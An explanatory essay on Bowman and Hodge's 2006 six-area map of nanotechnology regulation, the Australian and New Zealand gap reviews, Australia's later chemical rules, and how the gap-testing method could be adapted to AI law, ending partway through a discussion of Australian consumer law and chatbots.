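# Bowman and Hodge's 2006 map of gaps in nanotechnology regulation, and its use as a method for AI

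## The 2006 paper and its six areas of law

In 2006 Diana Bowman and Graeme Hodge, of Monash University in Australia, published "Nanotechnology: Mapping the wild regulatory frontier" in the journal *Futures*. They wanted to identify which parts of the law bear on a technology that few legislators had yet considered, and they sorted those parts into six areas. They argued that in Australia commercial progress was outpacing the safeguards the public expected. Regulators now have a similar problem with artificial intelligence, which is also used in many kinds of product, and the map gives them one way to start.

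### Nanotechnology around 2006

Nanotechnology means making and manipulating materials and devices at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, the range given in Policy Futures' *Unpacking Nanotechnology*. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.

A material engineered at this size, a nanomaterial, can behave quite differently from the same substance in bulk. In *A Small Matter of Regulation*, Bowman and Hodge (2007) give two reasons, taken from a 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering. Small particles have more surface for their mass, and quantum effects start to matter. Surface is where a material touches its surroundings and reacts with them. A cube with sides of length L has 6/L of surface per unit of volume, which grows tenfold each time the sides shrink tenfold. A one-centimetre cube has six square centimetres of surface. Cut into cubes ten nanometres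 wide, the same material has 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts. Quantum effects can change how a material conducts electricity or absorbs light.

Zinc oxide, for example, is white as an ordinary powder, but its nanoscale particles are too small to scatter much visible light, so a sunscreen that contains them looks clear on the skin and still blocks ultraviolet. Reports at the time put carbon nanotubes, which are hollow tubes of rolled carbon sheet, at 100 times the strength of steel and a sixth of the weight. The novelty of these materials also caused worry. The few toxicity data then available suggested that some nanomaterials could damage skin, brain and lung tissue, or persist in the environment.

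Hundreds of nanotechnology products, most of them mundane, were on sale by early 2007, including cosmetics, car paints, sporting goods, pesticides and digital cameras. 2020 Science's *Living in a post chemistry world* (2009), a set of notes for a talk on regulation, describes most people's experience of nanotechnology as sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. The self-replicating molecular robots that the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined in the 1980s were nowhere near being sold, and Bowman and Hodge class them as science fiction.

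One product did cause alarm in March 2006, when more than a hundred people in Germany had breathing trouble after using a bathroom cleaner called MagicNano, and six of them went to hospital. Jack Stilgoe, then a researcher at the think-tank Demos, pointed out that the cleaner had been on sale for only three days before the recall, yet the word "nano" was enough to unsettle a whole industry. A later analysis found that its particles were too large to count as nanoscale. The case fits an argument Hodge and Bowman made with Andrew Maynard in *Nanotechnology* (2014), that people should treat "nanotechnology" partly as a brand, separate from the several sciences it covers and from the language of regulation.

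### What Bowman and Hodge were asking

In 1989, before there were nanotechnology products to regulate, David Forrest asked whether regulators could respond to the technology quickly enough. By 2006 the answers differed widely. J. Clarence Davies, who reviewed the American statutes for the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, thought they suffered from weak legal authority, limited resources or both, and he favoured a new law. The US Food and Drug Administration thought its existing toxicity tests were "probably adequate" for most of the nanotechnology products it would see. Gary Marchant and Doug Sylvester expected much of the regulation to cross national borders eventually, but not soon.

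In 2004 Hodge and Bowman set out five research questions for governments, one of which was how well existing national regimes cope with nanotechnology. Their 2006 paper examines that question for Australia, where separate agencies regulate food, medicines, industrial chemicals, pesticides and workplaces. Bowman and Hodge suggest that nanotechnology blurs the boundaries between these agencies because it combines several sciences. As more products reach the market, the agencies need to be more open with one another and with government about who covers what. If this is left unsettled, any existing regulatory gap, where rules do not apply to the new technology or apply less well than to conventional products, could widen.

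Bowman and Hodge also wrote that governments were putting public money into research but were "noticeably unenthusiastic" about new rules to reduce risk. They concluded that governments should act early in each area of law, and cited the failure over asbestos as a warning.

Nobody had shown in 2006 that a nanomaterial on sale in Australia was injuring people. Bowman and Hodge based their case on the fact that products were multiplying quickly while toxicology was moving slowly. That seems enough to justify checking the existing rules. It is less clear that it justifies any particular new rule, but the map does not depend on whether it does.

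### The six areas

Bowman and Hodge reproduced the 2006 model in their 2007 article, with quotations from the original paper. They call its divisions "regulatory frontiers". In plainer terms these are six areas of law:

- product safety, for the food, cosmetics, medicines and other goods that people buy or use
- privacy and civil liberties, where the obvious worry is a sensor too small to notice
- occupational health and safety, for workers who make nanomaterials and may breathe them in
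- intellectual property, mainly patents, some of which the campaigners at the ETC Group thought broad enough to take in entire classes of the periodic table
- international law, from trade agreements to arms control
- environmental law, for whatever ends up in air, water or soil

Health has no area of its own, although concern about toxicity largely prompted the map. Medicines and medical devices fall under product safety, harm to workers' lungs under occupational health and safety, and river contamination under environmental law. Military uses also have no area of their own. They fit best under international law, since the existing limits on weapons are mostly treaties, though a defence ministry's purchases for its own forces are harder to place. In 2004, Robert Pinson had already asked whether the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions would cover nanotechnology, and concluded that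 some uses needed a moderate new regime.

The 2007 article contains no argument for having six areas, or for these six in particular. They read like a list a sensible lawyer would draw up, and are probably best used that way.

### A pyramid for each area

Bowman and Hodge place an enforcement pyramid inside each area. They take the idea from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Some of the book's evidence came from a 1986 study of Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky.

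The original pyramid addresses an old dispute about whether businesses obey the law because they fear punishment or because someone has persuaded them. Ayres and Braithwaite's chapter *The Benign Big Gun* starts from work by John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The firm can save money by cheating and the regulator can respond with penalties, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Scholz found that a regulator often does best with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, punishing a firm that cheats, and forgiving it once it complies.

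Braithwaite's fieldwork supported the same conclusion for a different reason. Even in places that never prosecuted nursing homes, inspectors found owners willing to make expensive changes because the law required them or because they agreed the residents would benefit. Treating such people as crooks insults them and erodes their good will, but relying on persuasion alone invites exploitation by firms that care only about money. Regulators therefore need both persuasion and punishment, in that order. The sequence in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) begins with persuasion, moves through warning letters and civil penalties, and ends with criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. Braithwaite explains in *Responsive regulation* that regulators should normally try cheap, gentle measures until they fail, and that firms cooperate with these measures because they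 can see that the regulator is able to escalate.

Bowman and Hodge keep Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid but fill it with kinds of legal instrument. Codes of practice sit towards the base with guidelines and other soft law, meaning measures that do not legally bind anyone. Licensing is higher, and hard law, the binding rules, is at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite describe what a regulator does next when a firm refuses to comply, while Bowman and Hodge's pyramid is closer to an inventory of the instruments available to a regulator at a given moment.

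The older theory still matters to the inventory. If firms cooperate at the base of a pyramid because they can see tougher measures above it, a voluntary code should work less well alone than when backed by a statute. Bowman and Hodge do not state this explicitly, but it follows from the idea they borrowed, and it is a reason to look at each pyramid as a whole rather than count its instruments.

Around all six pyramids, Bowman and Hodge draw a wider setting of public policy, international norms, social and ethical issues, and dialogue among stakeholders. In 2006 the International Organization for Standardization had just set up a committee to agree on terms and measurements. Without these, legislators can hardly define what a rule covers. The ETC Group wanted a moratorium on the use and release of manufactured nanoparticles, while another campaign group, Environmental Defense, was working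 with industry. The wider setting overlaps with the pyramids. For example, a guideline from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a forum of thirty mostly wealthy countries, is both an international norm and soft law within a member country's environmental pyramid.

### One pyramid, from guideline to statute

Bowman and Hodge name enough British instruments in their 2007 article to build a pyramid for chemicals in the environment, though they do not fill in a complete one themselves.

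The lowest level consists of guidelines from the OECD, whose working party on manufactured nanomaterials first met in October 2006. The guidelines are not binding, but a member country that accepts them signals that it intends to follow them. The next level up is the Voluntary Reporting Scheme for Engineered Nanoscale Materials, which Britain's environment department, Defra, launched in September 2006. Companies could choose whether to tell the government what they were making.

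The lowest level of binding rules is the Notification of New Substances Regulations 1993, which require a company to notify the authorities of a new chemical. Their trigger, the condition that must be met before they apply, is that the chemical is new, and an old chemical in nanoscale form did not meet it. The European Union was about to replace those regulations with REACH, its scheme for registering, evaluating and authorising chemicals. Authorisation is close to a licence, so REACH would supply the level that was otherwise missing. The highest level is an Act of Parliament, the Environmental Protection Act 1990.

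This pyramid had something on nearly every level, but only the lower two levels had anything written for nanomaterials, and neither was binding on companies.

### Four countries in 2007

The 2007 article carries the method beyond Australia to Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bowman and Hodge fill in three of the six areas: occupational health and safety, product safety and environmental law. For each they list the responsible bodies and the main legislation. The bodies were these:

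| | Australia | Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-specific regulator | No | No | No | No |
| Nano-specific legislation | No | No | No | No |
| Workplaces | Safety and Compensation Council | Health and labour ministry | Health and Safety Executive | Department of Labor |
| Industrial chemicals | National chemicals scheme (NICNAS) | Economy, health and environment ministries | Health and Safety Executive; Defra | Environmental Protection Agency |
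| Medicines and devices | Therapeutic Goods Administration | Medical devices agency | British and European medicines agencies | Food and Drug Administration |
| Cosmetics | NICNAS | Medical devices agency | Health and trade departments | Food and Drug Administration |
| Food | Food Standards Australia New Zealand | Health and labour ministry | Food Standards Agency | Food and Drug Administration |
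| Pesticides and veterinary medicines | Pesticides authority | Agriculture ministry | Pesticides Safety Directorate; Health and Safety Executive | Food and Drug Administration |
| Environment | Environment department | Environment ministry | Environment Agency | Environmental Protection Agency |

(One entry needs correcting. The pesticide statute that Bowman and Hodge cite for the United States is the Environmental Protection Agency's to administer. The Food and Drug Administration's part of that row is veterinary medicines.)

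Despite the "no" in every column, nanotechnology was regulated by default whenever a product fell within rules written for another purpose. Six Australian bodies shared the seven rows. Bowman and Hodge think this kind of division makes a product more likely to slip between agencies, and give the example of carbon nanotubes, which might go into chemicals, medical devices and veterinary products. That is plausible but not obvious, since several agencies also have several chances to notice a problem. Bowman and Hodge do show that overlap causes confusion. StarLink, a genetically modified American maize, was legally a crop, a food and a pesticide, and needed risk assessments from three agencies.

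Bowman and Hodge treat the areas outside the table unevenly. They discuss patents and trade law at some length, but include privacy and civil liberties on the map without analyzing them. Their discussion of trade law shows that the six areas are not independent of one another. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that wants stricter controls on nanoscale ingredients in food than international standards support must justify them with a scientific risk assessment or fit them into a narrow exception for provisional measures. International law therefore limits what a government can put in its own product safety pyramid.

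Bowman and Hodge also use the regulation of genetically modified organisms as a precedent for what a nanotechnology-specific regime might look like. The European Union regulates the process of genetic modification as a possible hazard in itself. The United States regulates the resulting products under existing statutes. Australia created a Gene Technology Regulator in 2001 but kept the older agencies, which must seek its advice and report their decisions to it. Bowman and Hodge expected nanotechnology regulators to face the same choice between regulating the process and regulating the products, but they did not expect a large set of new rules in the short to medium term.

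They were broadly right about the pace. In food and agriculture, according to QAAFI's *Moving policy forward for nanotechnology*, only the European Union and Switzerland have since passed provisions specifically for nanotechnology, while other countries have relied on guidance. Australia still divides the work among existing agencies. According to the list in the Australian Academy of Science's *Nanotechnology Regulation in Australia*, the consumer regulator handles any consumer product containing nanomaterials that no other agency covers, a backstop missing from the 2007 table. A government-commissioned review from Monash found no immediate need for major changes, as Lab Online's *Shaping up to the nanotechnology challenge* (2008) reported, but Jeffcoat et al. (2023) still see significant gaps and want a more precautionary approach.

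### Where to look, and whether a rule applies

A regulator assessing a carbon nanotube can use the map to identify where to look: the chemicals scheme, the workplace rules, the patent office, the waste rules and, if the tube will carry a drug, the medicines regulator. The map is useful in practice mainly because, without it, a regulator could easily check only the chemicals law.

An entry in the table means that an agency and a statute exist for that kind of product. It does not mean that the statute's trigger is met, or that the tests it requires would detect a hazard that depends on size. For example, Australia's Industrial Chemicals (Notification and Assessment) Act 1989 is in the table, but a carbon nanotube did not automatically count as a new chemical under the Act because it consists only of carbon.

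## How to test an existing law for gaps

Bowman and Hodge turned to triggers in 2007, when they and Karinne Ludlow, of Monash's law faculty, reviewed Australia's federal regulation for the government. Their report is usually called the Monash review, and NICNAS's *Proposal for Regulatory Reform of Industrial Nanomaterials* (2009) reprints its chapter of findings. New Zealand's science ministry then wanted a similar study of the country's laws. *A Review of the Adequacy of New Zealand's Regulatory Systems* (Gavaghan and Moore, 2011) closely followed the Australian method.

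Both teams took one legal framework at a time, meaning a statute, the regulations under it and the agency in charge, and asked the same five questions about it:

- What triggers the framework, and what falls within its scope?
- Does anyone need approval before making, importing or selling the product?
- Does anyone assess its safety for people?
- Does anyone assess its safety for the environment?
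- Does anyone monitor it once it is on sale?

By these tests, Australian law covers a nanoscale pesticide fairly well. Nobody may supply a pesticide until the pesticides authority has registered it, and the authority must first be satisfied that the product is neither an undue hazard to the people who handle it nor likely to have unintended harmful effects on the environment. The law covers a food with a nanoscale ingredient less well, because Australia regulates food without an environmental risk assessment.

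Gavaghan and Moore stress that calling something a regulatory gap does not imply that anyone made a mistake or that anyone should act. For example, New Zealand did not require food labels to mention nanomaterials. Some people they consulted thought this was an obvious gap, while some regulators thought it was a considered decision and should not be called a gap. Gavaghan and Moore reported both views. The number of gaps found in a law therefore does not measure how bad the law is.

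A separate team at Cardiff University had already done something similar for the British government. In *An Overview of the Framework of Current Regulation*, Frater, Stokes and colleagues (2006) started from the products instead of the statutes. They listed current uses of nanomaterials, identified the British and European rules that applied to each, and followed the materials from the laboratory to disposal. This showed that if nobody classes a substance as hazardous at the start, nobody has to produce new data on it later, even when a material that was harmless inside a product accumulates in a landfill.

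### Six kinds of gap

Many laws regulate substances by name, using lists of prohibited or permitted substances. A nanoscale form that counts as the same substance has the same legal status as the bulk form. Ludlow, Bowman and Hodge called this "possibly the most significant potential gap". It affected every framework they examined except the one for gene technology, and it affected industrial chemicals most. New Zealand had the same problem with food, which in many circumstances needed a safety assessment before sale only if it met the criteria for a "novel food". Frater and colleagues also found this gap in British law, and noted that the supplier, who has an interest in the answer, may be the first to judge whether two substances are equivalent.

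Other triggers depend on weight or volume. Australia's transport code, for instance, did not cover small consignments of dangerous goods. The Monash team worried that limits chosen for bulk materials might not suit nanomaterials, that it was hard to measure how much nanomaterial was present, and that companies were making too little to reach the limits often. They thought low production was probably the most important problem at the time.

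Some rules apply only when a regulator knows enough about a danger. Australian food law prohibited materials from touching food if the contact was "likely to cause bodily harm", which nobody can show until toxicologists have studied the material. Under New Zealand's hazardous substances law, officials had to be cautious where the science was uncertain, but the Environmental Risk Management Authority, which administered the law, thought this gave it no power to act on "suspicions but little or no evidence". Gavaghan and Moore point out that scientific uncertainty often consists of just such suspicions. They suggest borrowing a rule from criminal law. Someone who objects to a nanomaterial would have to produce some evidence of risk, and the manufacturer would then have to prove that the risk was unfounded or under control.

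A law can also apply in full and still rely on the wrong test. The pesticides authority could in theory refuse to register any nanoscale product whose safety it doubted, but in practice it needed grounds such as toxicity, and the methods for measuring toxicity came from work on conventional chemicals. It could reject results from an unsuitable method only if it knew the method was unsuitable. The forms used by NICNAS, the national chemicals regulator, had a similar weakness. Companies seeking a certificate for a solid chemical had to state what percentages of its particles were smaller than 10 micrometres and smaller than 100 micrometres. Ten micrometres is a hundred times the upper limit of the nanoscale, so a powder of five-micrometre grains and a powder made entirely of nanoparticles would have produced the same answers.

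Research exemptions were deliberate and unrelated to nanotechnology. Australia's workplace rules, for example, exempted genuine research on certain listed carcinogens. Ludlow, Bowman and Hodge included such exemptions because so many nanomaterials were still in the laboratory that an exemption meant for a brief early stage could cover most of the activity.

Lastly, some Australian rules rely on documents written elsewhere. Plastic that touches food could satisfy the food code by complying with international documents, and anyone shipping hazardous waste had to follow the Basel Convention, a treaty on that trade. If those documents do not cover nanoscale hazards, the Australian rules do not either, and the agencies that enforce the rules do not control the documents' wording.

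### What a weight limit measures

The research exemption for industrial chemicals shows how much a weight limit can exempt. In 2009, according to NICNAS, a company could import or make up to 100 kilograms of a new chemical for research in any twelve months without first notifying the regulator. Other exemptions depended on the chemical's hazard or required the company to show that there was no unreasonable risk, but this one did neither. The company had nothing to report below 100 grams. Between 100 grams and 10 kilograms, it could report the number of chemicals used without naming them, and from 10 kilograms it had to report their names and quantities.

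Now take an invented powder with a density of two grams per cubic centimetre, so that 100 kilograms of it fill 0.05 cubic metres. Suppose that the grains are cubes, so that their surface per unit of volume is again 6/L:

| Side of each cube | Calculation | Surface of 100 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | 6 ÷ 0.00001 m × 0.05 m³ | 30,000 square metres |
| 10 nanometres | 6 ÷ 0.00000001 m × 0.05 m³ | 30 square kilometres |

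Gram for gram, the fine powder has a thousand times the surface area of the coarse one, so 100 grams of it have as much surface as 100 kilograms of the coarse powder. A laboratory with slightly less than 100 grams would have had nothing to report. A laboratory that made 60 kilograms a year (also an invented figure) would have had 18 square kilometres of surface and still been exempt.

A limit in kilograms takes no account of surface area, which can affect how harmful a material is. Shape, solubility and chemistry matter too, and a large surface of something inert may do no harm.

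### Who can close a gap

Gavaghan and Moore also sorted gaps by where in the system they arise. Some are in the statute itself, which the legislature has to amend. Others come from regulatory policy, the way an agency reads and applies its statute, which the agency can change itself. Enforcement gaps arise when the statute and policy are adequate but companies do not comply, perhaps because they have not heard of the rule or nobody checks. Closing these gaps may take inspectors, money, or a compulsory duty in place of a voluntary one.

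One of their cases is a washing machine that releases very small silver particles into the wash to kill bacteria. New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act deals with substances, but the machine would probably count as a "manufactured article" and so fall outside the authority's remit. This is fairly arbitrary, since the law would treat a product designed to make a potentially hazardous substance differently from one that already contains it.

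Gavaghan and Moore found a provision in the Act that might let the authority extend its remit to such machines. If the provision allows this, the gap is in policy and the authority can close it without new legislation. Otherwise, Parliament has to amend the Act.

Either way, someone would have to enforce the rule. In New Zealand, manufacturers already had to notify the authority of any cosmetic that contained nanomaterials, but until recently most had apparently ignored the requirement. A new Act would not have helped with that. It helps to identify the kind of gap before drafting a statute, which is slow to pass and may not address the problem.

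Robert Lee and Elen Stokes, who had both worked on the Cardiff review, made a related criticism of such exercises in 2009, arguing that knowing a regulation covers nanotechnology gives little indication of how well it protects anyone. Adding enforcement to the analysis partly addresses this criticism, though a lawyer can learn only a limited amount about what inspectors do from reading statutes.

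### "Generally well suited", compared with what?

The Monash review's main conclusion was that Australia's federal frameworks were "generally well suited" to managing the risks of nanomaterials. The review found no framework that generally failed to apply to a family of products because nanomaterials were present. Its baseline for judging whether a gap existed was the level of protection that the same frameworks gave for conventional products.

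This makes the verdict weaker than it sounds. Australia did not assess food or medicines, conventional or nanoscale, for environmental risk before consumers used them, so by the Monash baseline it treated them equally. Ludlow, Bowman and Hodge acknowledge this. Whether equal treatment is good enough depends on whether nanomaterials significantly increase the environmental risk, a question they considered outside their remit. Gavaghan and Moore point out that where New Zealand's law is weak for conventional products, it will be weak for nanomaterials too.

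The washing machine is a good test of this baseline. New Zealand's authority had no remit over manufactured articles of any kind, so the buyer of the silver machine was no less protected than the buyer of an ordinary one, even though the silver machine, unlike an ordinary one, releases silver particles into the drains.

A relative baseline is still useful because lawyers can apply it before the toxicology results are available and without first settling how safe is safe enough. It also keeps them from blaming a new technology for old failures. However, readers may mistake "well suited" for "safe". A review could reduce that risk by reporting separately, for each framework, whether the new products get the same treatment as the old ones and whether that treatment is adequate.

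The Monash baseline also covers only health, safety and the environment, so it is narrower than the 2006 map, which covers six areas of law. The verdict therefore does not cover privacy or patents, and it includes international law only where an Australian rule relies on a foreign document.

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had reached a similar view in 2004. They thought that existing frameworks were broad enough "for the foreseeable future" and that a separate regulator was unnecessary. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the British government, agreed in 2008 that the existing framework could be adapted. Davies, by contrast, called for a new law in the United States in 2006.

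Part of this disagreement comes from asking different questions about different countries. The Royal Society asked whether British law was broad enough to cover nanomaterials, while Davies asked whether American agencies had the power and money to act on the nanomaterials their laws covered, so both can be right. Later reviews mostly support the Royal Society on breadth, since neither the Monash team nor Gavaghan and Moore thought wholesale change was necessary. The evidence on agencies' powers leans towards Davies, because few companies responded when the Australian and British governments asked them to report their nanomaterials voluntarily. This is not evidence about American statutes, but it suggests that an agency without the power to demand data will not get much. A list of gaps cannot settle the remaining dispute over whether to repair old laws one at a time or write a new one.

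By 2009 Davies had become more pessimistic about later generations of nanotechnology, which he thought needed "nothing less than a completely new system". Gavaghan and Moore did not go that far, but they limited their conclusions to products already on sale or close to it, and expected to have to revise them. New medicines that combined a drug and a device were already difficult to fit under New Zealand's Medicines Act of 1981. Reviewers who find the existing law adequate should therefore date that finding and plan to repeat the review.

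### What Australia changed

NICNAS responded to the Monash review with proposals in November 2009. It would keep the 100-kilogram research limit but require companies to name their nanomaterials once they used more than 100 grams a year. New nanomaterials for commercial use would lose the small-volume exemptions, so NICNAS would assess them before sale instead of auditing them afterwards. If a permit applicant lacked particle-size data that NICNAS wanted, NICNAS would assume the chemical was nanoscale.

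In *Australia considers proposal for nanoregulatory reform*, Monica and Bowman (2009) called the proposals well balanced but complained that they "largely" ignored the hardest topic, which was whether nanoscale versions of chemicals already on the national inventory should count as new. Bowman was not a neutral judge, since she had helped write the review that put this gap first, but the complaint was accurate. Bergeson (2010) reported in *Australia Announces Adjustments To NICNAS New Chemicals Processes For Industrial Nanomaterials* that the changes taking effect in January 2011 applied only to new chemicals. According to *Nanotechnology proposed legislation*, a page from VTHC, the trade union council in Victoria, the government put the question of existing chemicals on hold pending a review of the whole scheme.

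The Australian Industrial Chemicals Introduction Scheme (AICIS) replaced NICNAS in July 2020 and treats weight differently. The rules in AICIS's *Consultation on amendments to the Industrial Chemicals (General Rules)* (2021) exempt up to 250 kilograms a year of an ordinary new chemical for research, but only 10 kilograms of a nanoscale one. A company has to report a nanoscale chemical in amounts between 10 and 100 kilograms, so the invented laboratory with its 60 kilograms would no longer be exempt. Ten kilograms of its powder still have as much surface area as ten tonnes of the coarse version, so the lower limit makes up for only part of the difference. Nobody has shown that surface area is the right thing to match.

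AICIS also proposed stating explicitly that the lower limit applies when a company has not determined whether its chemical is nanoscale. Bergeson & Campbell, an American law firm, reported that in November 2021 the minister signed amendments that included nanoscale provisions. This partly closes the gap about knowledge, because a company can no longer get a higher limit by not checking whether its chemical is nanoscale.

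A new chemical needs an assessment before anyone may import or make it for commercial use if it meets all four conditions in AICIS's *Step 4.1 Introductions that are always medium to high risk*: it is a solid or in a dispersion, at least half of its particles are nanoscale, it is not soluble, and the nanoscale part is not incidental. A company must also apply for the assessment if it cannot show that its chemical falls outside these conditions.

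The half refers to the number of particles, not their weight. One ten-micrometre cube has the volume of a billion ten-nanometre cubes, so a milligram of the smaller cubes in a tonne of the larger ones would make up half of all the particles. This is presumably why the rule has a condition about incidental particles. Without it, the rule could cover a lot of ordinary powders that happen to contain a little very fine dust.

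Before any of this applies, a company must check whether its chemical is already on the inventory. The inventory identifies chemicals by the names and numbers assigned by the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), an American registry. According to AICIS's *Step 0*, a listed chemical with no special terms needs no further categorisation. Bergeson and Hutton (2020), in *Australia Releases Extra Guidance on Categorizing Chemicals at the Nanoscale under AICIS*, quote the regulator as saying that a nanoscale form counts as listed if it has the same CAS number as the bulk chemical. The white pigment titanium dioxide, for example, has the number 13463-67-7, so the four conditions would not apply to a nanoscale version sold under that number unless the inventory entry had special terms.

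Carbon nanotubes have their own registry number. Freyr's *Australia's AICIS Adds Industrial Chemicals to Inventory Following Five-Year Post-Assessment Period* (2026) reports that they joined the inventory in January 2026, five years after the regulator issued an assessment certificate for them. The gap about names has therefore closed for carbon nanotubes but remains open for materials without a separate number. Whether it closes for a material now depends on how a foreign registry assigns numbers, which is similar to the gap about international documents.

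Later writers disagree about how much more Australia should do. Solaiman, Yamauchi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Nanotechnology and its medical applications* that strict rules on medical experiments would be premature and could hold back the research needed to discover any harm. But they concede that current regulation is not enough to keep the public safe from nanotechnology products. Jeffcoat, Di Lernia and New (2023), in *Letting the Market Decide?*, want a single independent body to oversee the field. Their main example is titanium dioxide in food.

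European officials had allowed titanium dioxide as a food additive for decades. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority recommended adding particle size to its specification, and in 2021, after assessing its nanoscale particles, concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe. The European Union withdrew its authorisation in January 2022. The Australian and New Zealand food regulator reviewed the additive later that year and found no evidence that the amounts people eat were a concern. Jeffcoat and colleagues treat this as a regulatory gap, but under New Zealand's categories it would be a policy gap at most, because the regulator had the power to act and decided that the evidence did not justify it. The science is contested in Europe as well. In November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a separate classification of titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled,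 partly because the European Commission had misjudged how reliable the studies were.

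## Applying the test to AI

The same procedure works for AI with a few changes. Nobody seems to have published an application of the 2006 map to AI, so the steps below are an adaptation, and its parallels between software and nanomaterials do not come from Bowman and Hodge. Several people who worked on nanotechnology have compared the two technologies more generally, and some of their findings affect where to start.

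### Lessons that others have drawn

Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024), including Bowman, come closest to a direct comparison. In *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, they treat biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI as separate cases and draw 15 lessons from them for quantum technology. They conclude from biotechnology that existing agencies and statutes can often regulate a new technology acceptably, much as the Australian and New Zealand reviews found for nanotechnology. They are more pessimistic about AI because it advances almost weekly while legislatures take years to act. In the meantime, they look to voluntary programmes, private standards and industry self-regulation.

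Their account of nanotechnology gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough. Many initiatives of this kind disappeared nearly as quickly as they appeared, while international work lasted longer. The International Organization for Standardization's committee has produced 110 standards, and an OECD programme generated data on 11 nanomaterials that improved official test methods. If AI follows this pattern, shared test methods will probably matter more than company pledges.

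Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired an American government working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, draws a different lesson. In The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, he and Sean Dudley credit nanotechnology's success to early engagement with people outside the field, including activists and educators. They complained in 2023 that American politicians were mostly consulting AI company chiefs and technical experts. It is hard to know how much the engagement achieved. Marchant and colleagues also praise it, but note that people had exaggerated the risks and that the technology mostly delivered ordinary products, which might have met little opposition anyway. Colin Gavaghan, who co-wrote the New Zealand review, does not seem to have published a comparison of the two fields.

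Microsoft commissioned a case study on the subject by Dionne, which appears in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at Microsoft, discusses it with Sullivan in the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Her main point is that the risk of a nanomaterial varies greatly between chemicals, consumer electronics, medicines and construction, so regulators of AI should test each application as well as the underlying model. Microsoft sells both, so it has an interest in how regulators divide the work. But the point fits titanium dioxide, which raises different questions in food and in paint. A Greenpeace campaigner quoted in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) regretted worrying about the "ology" instead of particular dangers, and thought this had probably wasted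 ten years.

### The steps

A review of AI law should therefore start with something narrower than "AI":

1. Choose one jurisdiction and one class of system, such as chatbots sold to the public in Australia.
2. List the laws that might apply in each of the six areas.
3. Find each law's trigger. Then ask the nanotechnology reviews' other four questions, from approval before sale to monitoring afterwards.
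4. State the baseline, and say whether it is the protection people get from older products or some independent standard.
5. Classify each gap by its cause, and by whether it lies in the statute, in an agency's policy or in enforcement.
6. Name the body that can close it.

The test would be more useful for AI with an added question about who can change the product after sale. A company can alter a chatbot overnight, but not a nanomaterial that a customer has taken home.

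For Australian chatbots and the computers that run them, the list might begin like this:

| Area of law | A law to start with | A question about its trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Australian Consumer Law | Is the chatbot a "good" or a "service"? |
| Privacy and civil liberties | Privacy Act 1988 | Is a guess about a user "personal information"? |
| Occupational health and safety | State work safety laws | Do an employer's duties cover software that allocates work? |
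| Intellectual property | Copyright Act 1968 | Did anyone copy the training material in Australia? |
| International law | Trans-Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP) | Would its limits on demanding source code block an inspection? |
| Environmental law | Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 | Does a new data centre need an assessment? |

### Consumer law, worked through

Product safety is the easiest area to work through, because the government has already done much of the work. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) draws on a public consultation from 15 October to 12 November 2024 and two roundtables. It covers goods and services through which consumers interact directly with an AI system. The Treasury excluded the law's fundamental principles, the parallel rules for financial products, and three difficult questions: whether safety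 standards should extend to more services, whether software needs its own consumer guarantees, and whether buyers of complex products should have less to prove.

The Treasury made six findings:

- The law's general protections are "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI products.
- Doubt about what is a good and what is a service makes the law harder to apply. Amending the definition of "goods" and improving guidance could reduce it.
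- The rules on remedies and liability remain appropriate, though a clearer definition of "manufacturer" might help.
- Manufacturers' defences also remain broadly appropriate, but may need technical changes where the maker keeps some control after sale.
- The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, does not need new powers because of AI.
- Australians get protection similar to, and sometimes better than, that of consumers in the European Union, Britain and Singapore.

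The first finding closely resembles the Monash review's verdict that Australian law was "generally well suited" to nanomaterials, and it has a similar baseline. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister responsible, made that baseline explicit in the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), a statement that compares buying an AI app with buying a toaster. Equal treatment may not help buyers much, however. The Treasury cites a 2023 survey of consumers who had complained about a problem with any kind of product. Of these, 31% had not yet got it resolved, and a third of the rest were unhappy with the result, so only about 46% had a resolution they were satisfied with. This is an enforcement gap, but it affects buyers of other products too, so it does not count against the law's treatment of AI.

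The comparison with other countries gives a second baseline, but it needs to specify the date of the laws being compared. A new European directive on defective products applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, injured people get better access to information, and in some circumstances the product is presumed defective. The Treasury knew the directive was coming, but a review comparing the laws in force in 2027 might reach a different answer.

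Some existing law works well for AI. A business must not mislead consumers, even unintentionally. This rule's trigger works because it depends on the effect on the customer, whatever technology produced it. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, the shop cannot use the fact that chatbots make things up as an excuse. The Treasury declined to soften the rule for small businesses, but noted that they may have a claim against whoever sold them the chatbot.

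### Goods, services and "new" chemicals

Other protections depend on whether the company sold goods or services. A manufacturer is liable for safety defects in goods. The minister can recall goods and set mandatory safety standards for them, but can set standards for services only if they relate to goods, such as installation or repair. These later controls are important because nobody has to approve a consumer chatbot before it is sold.

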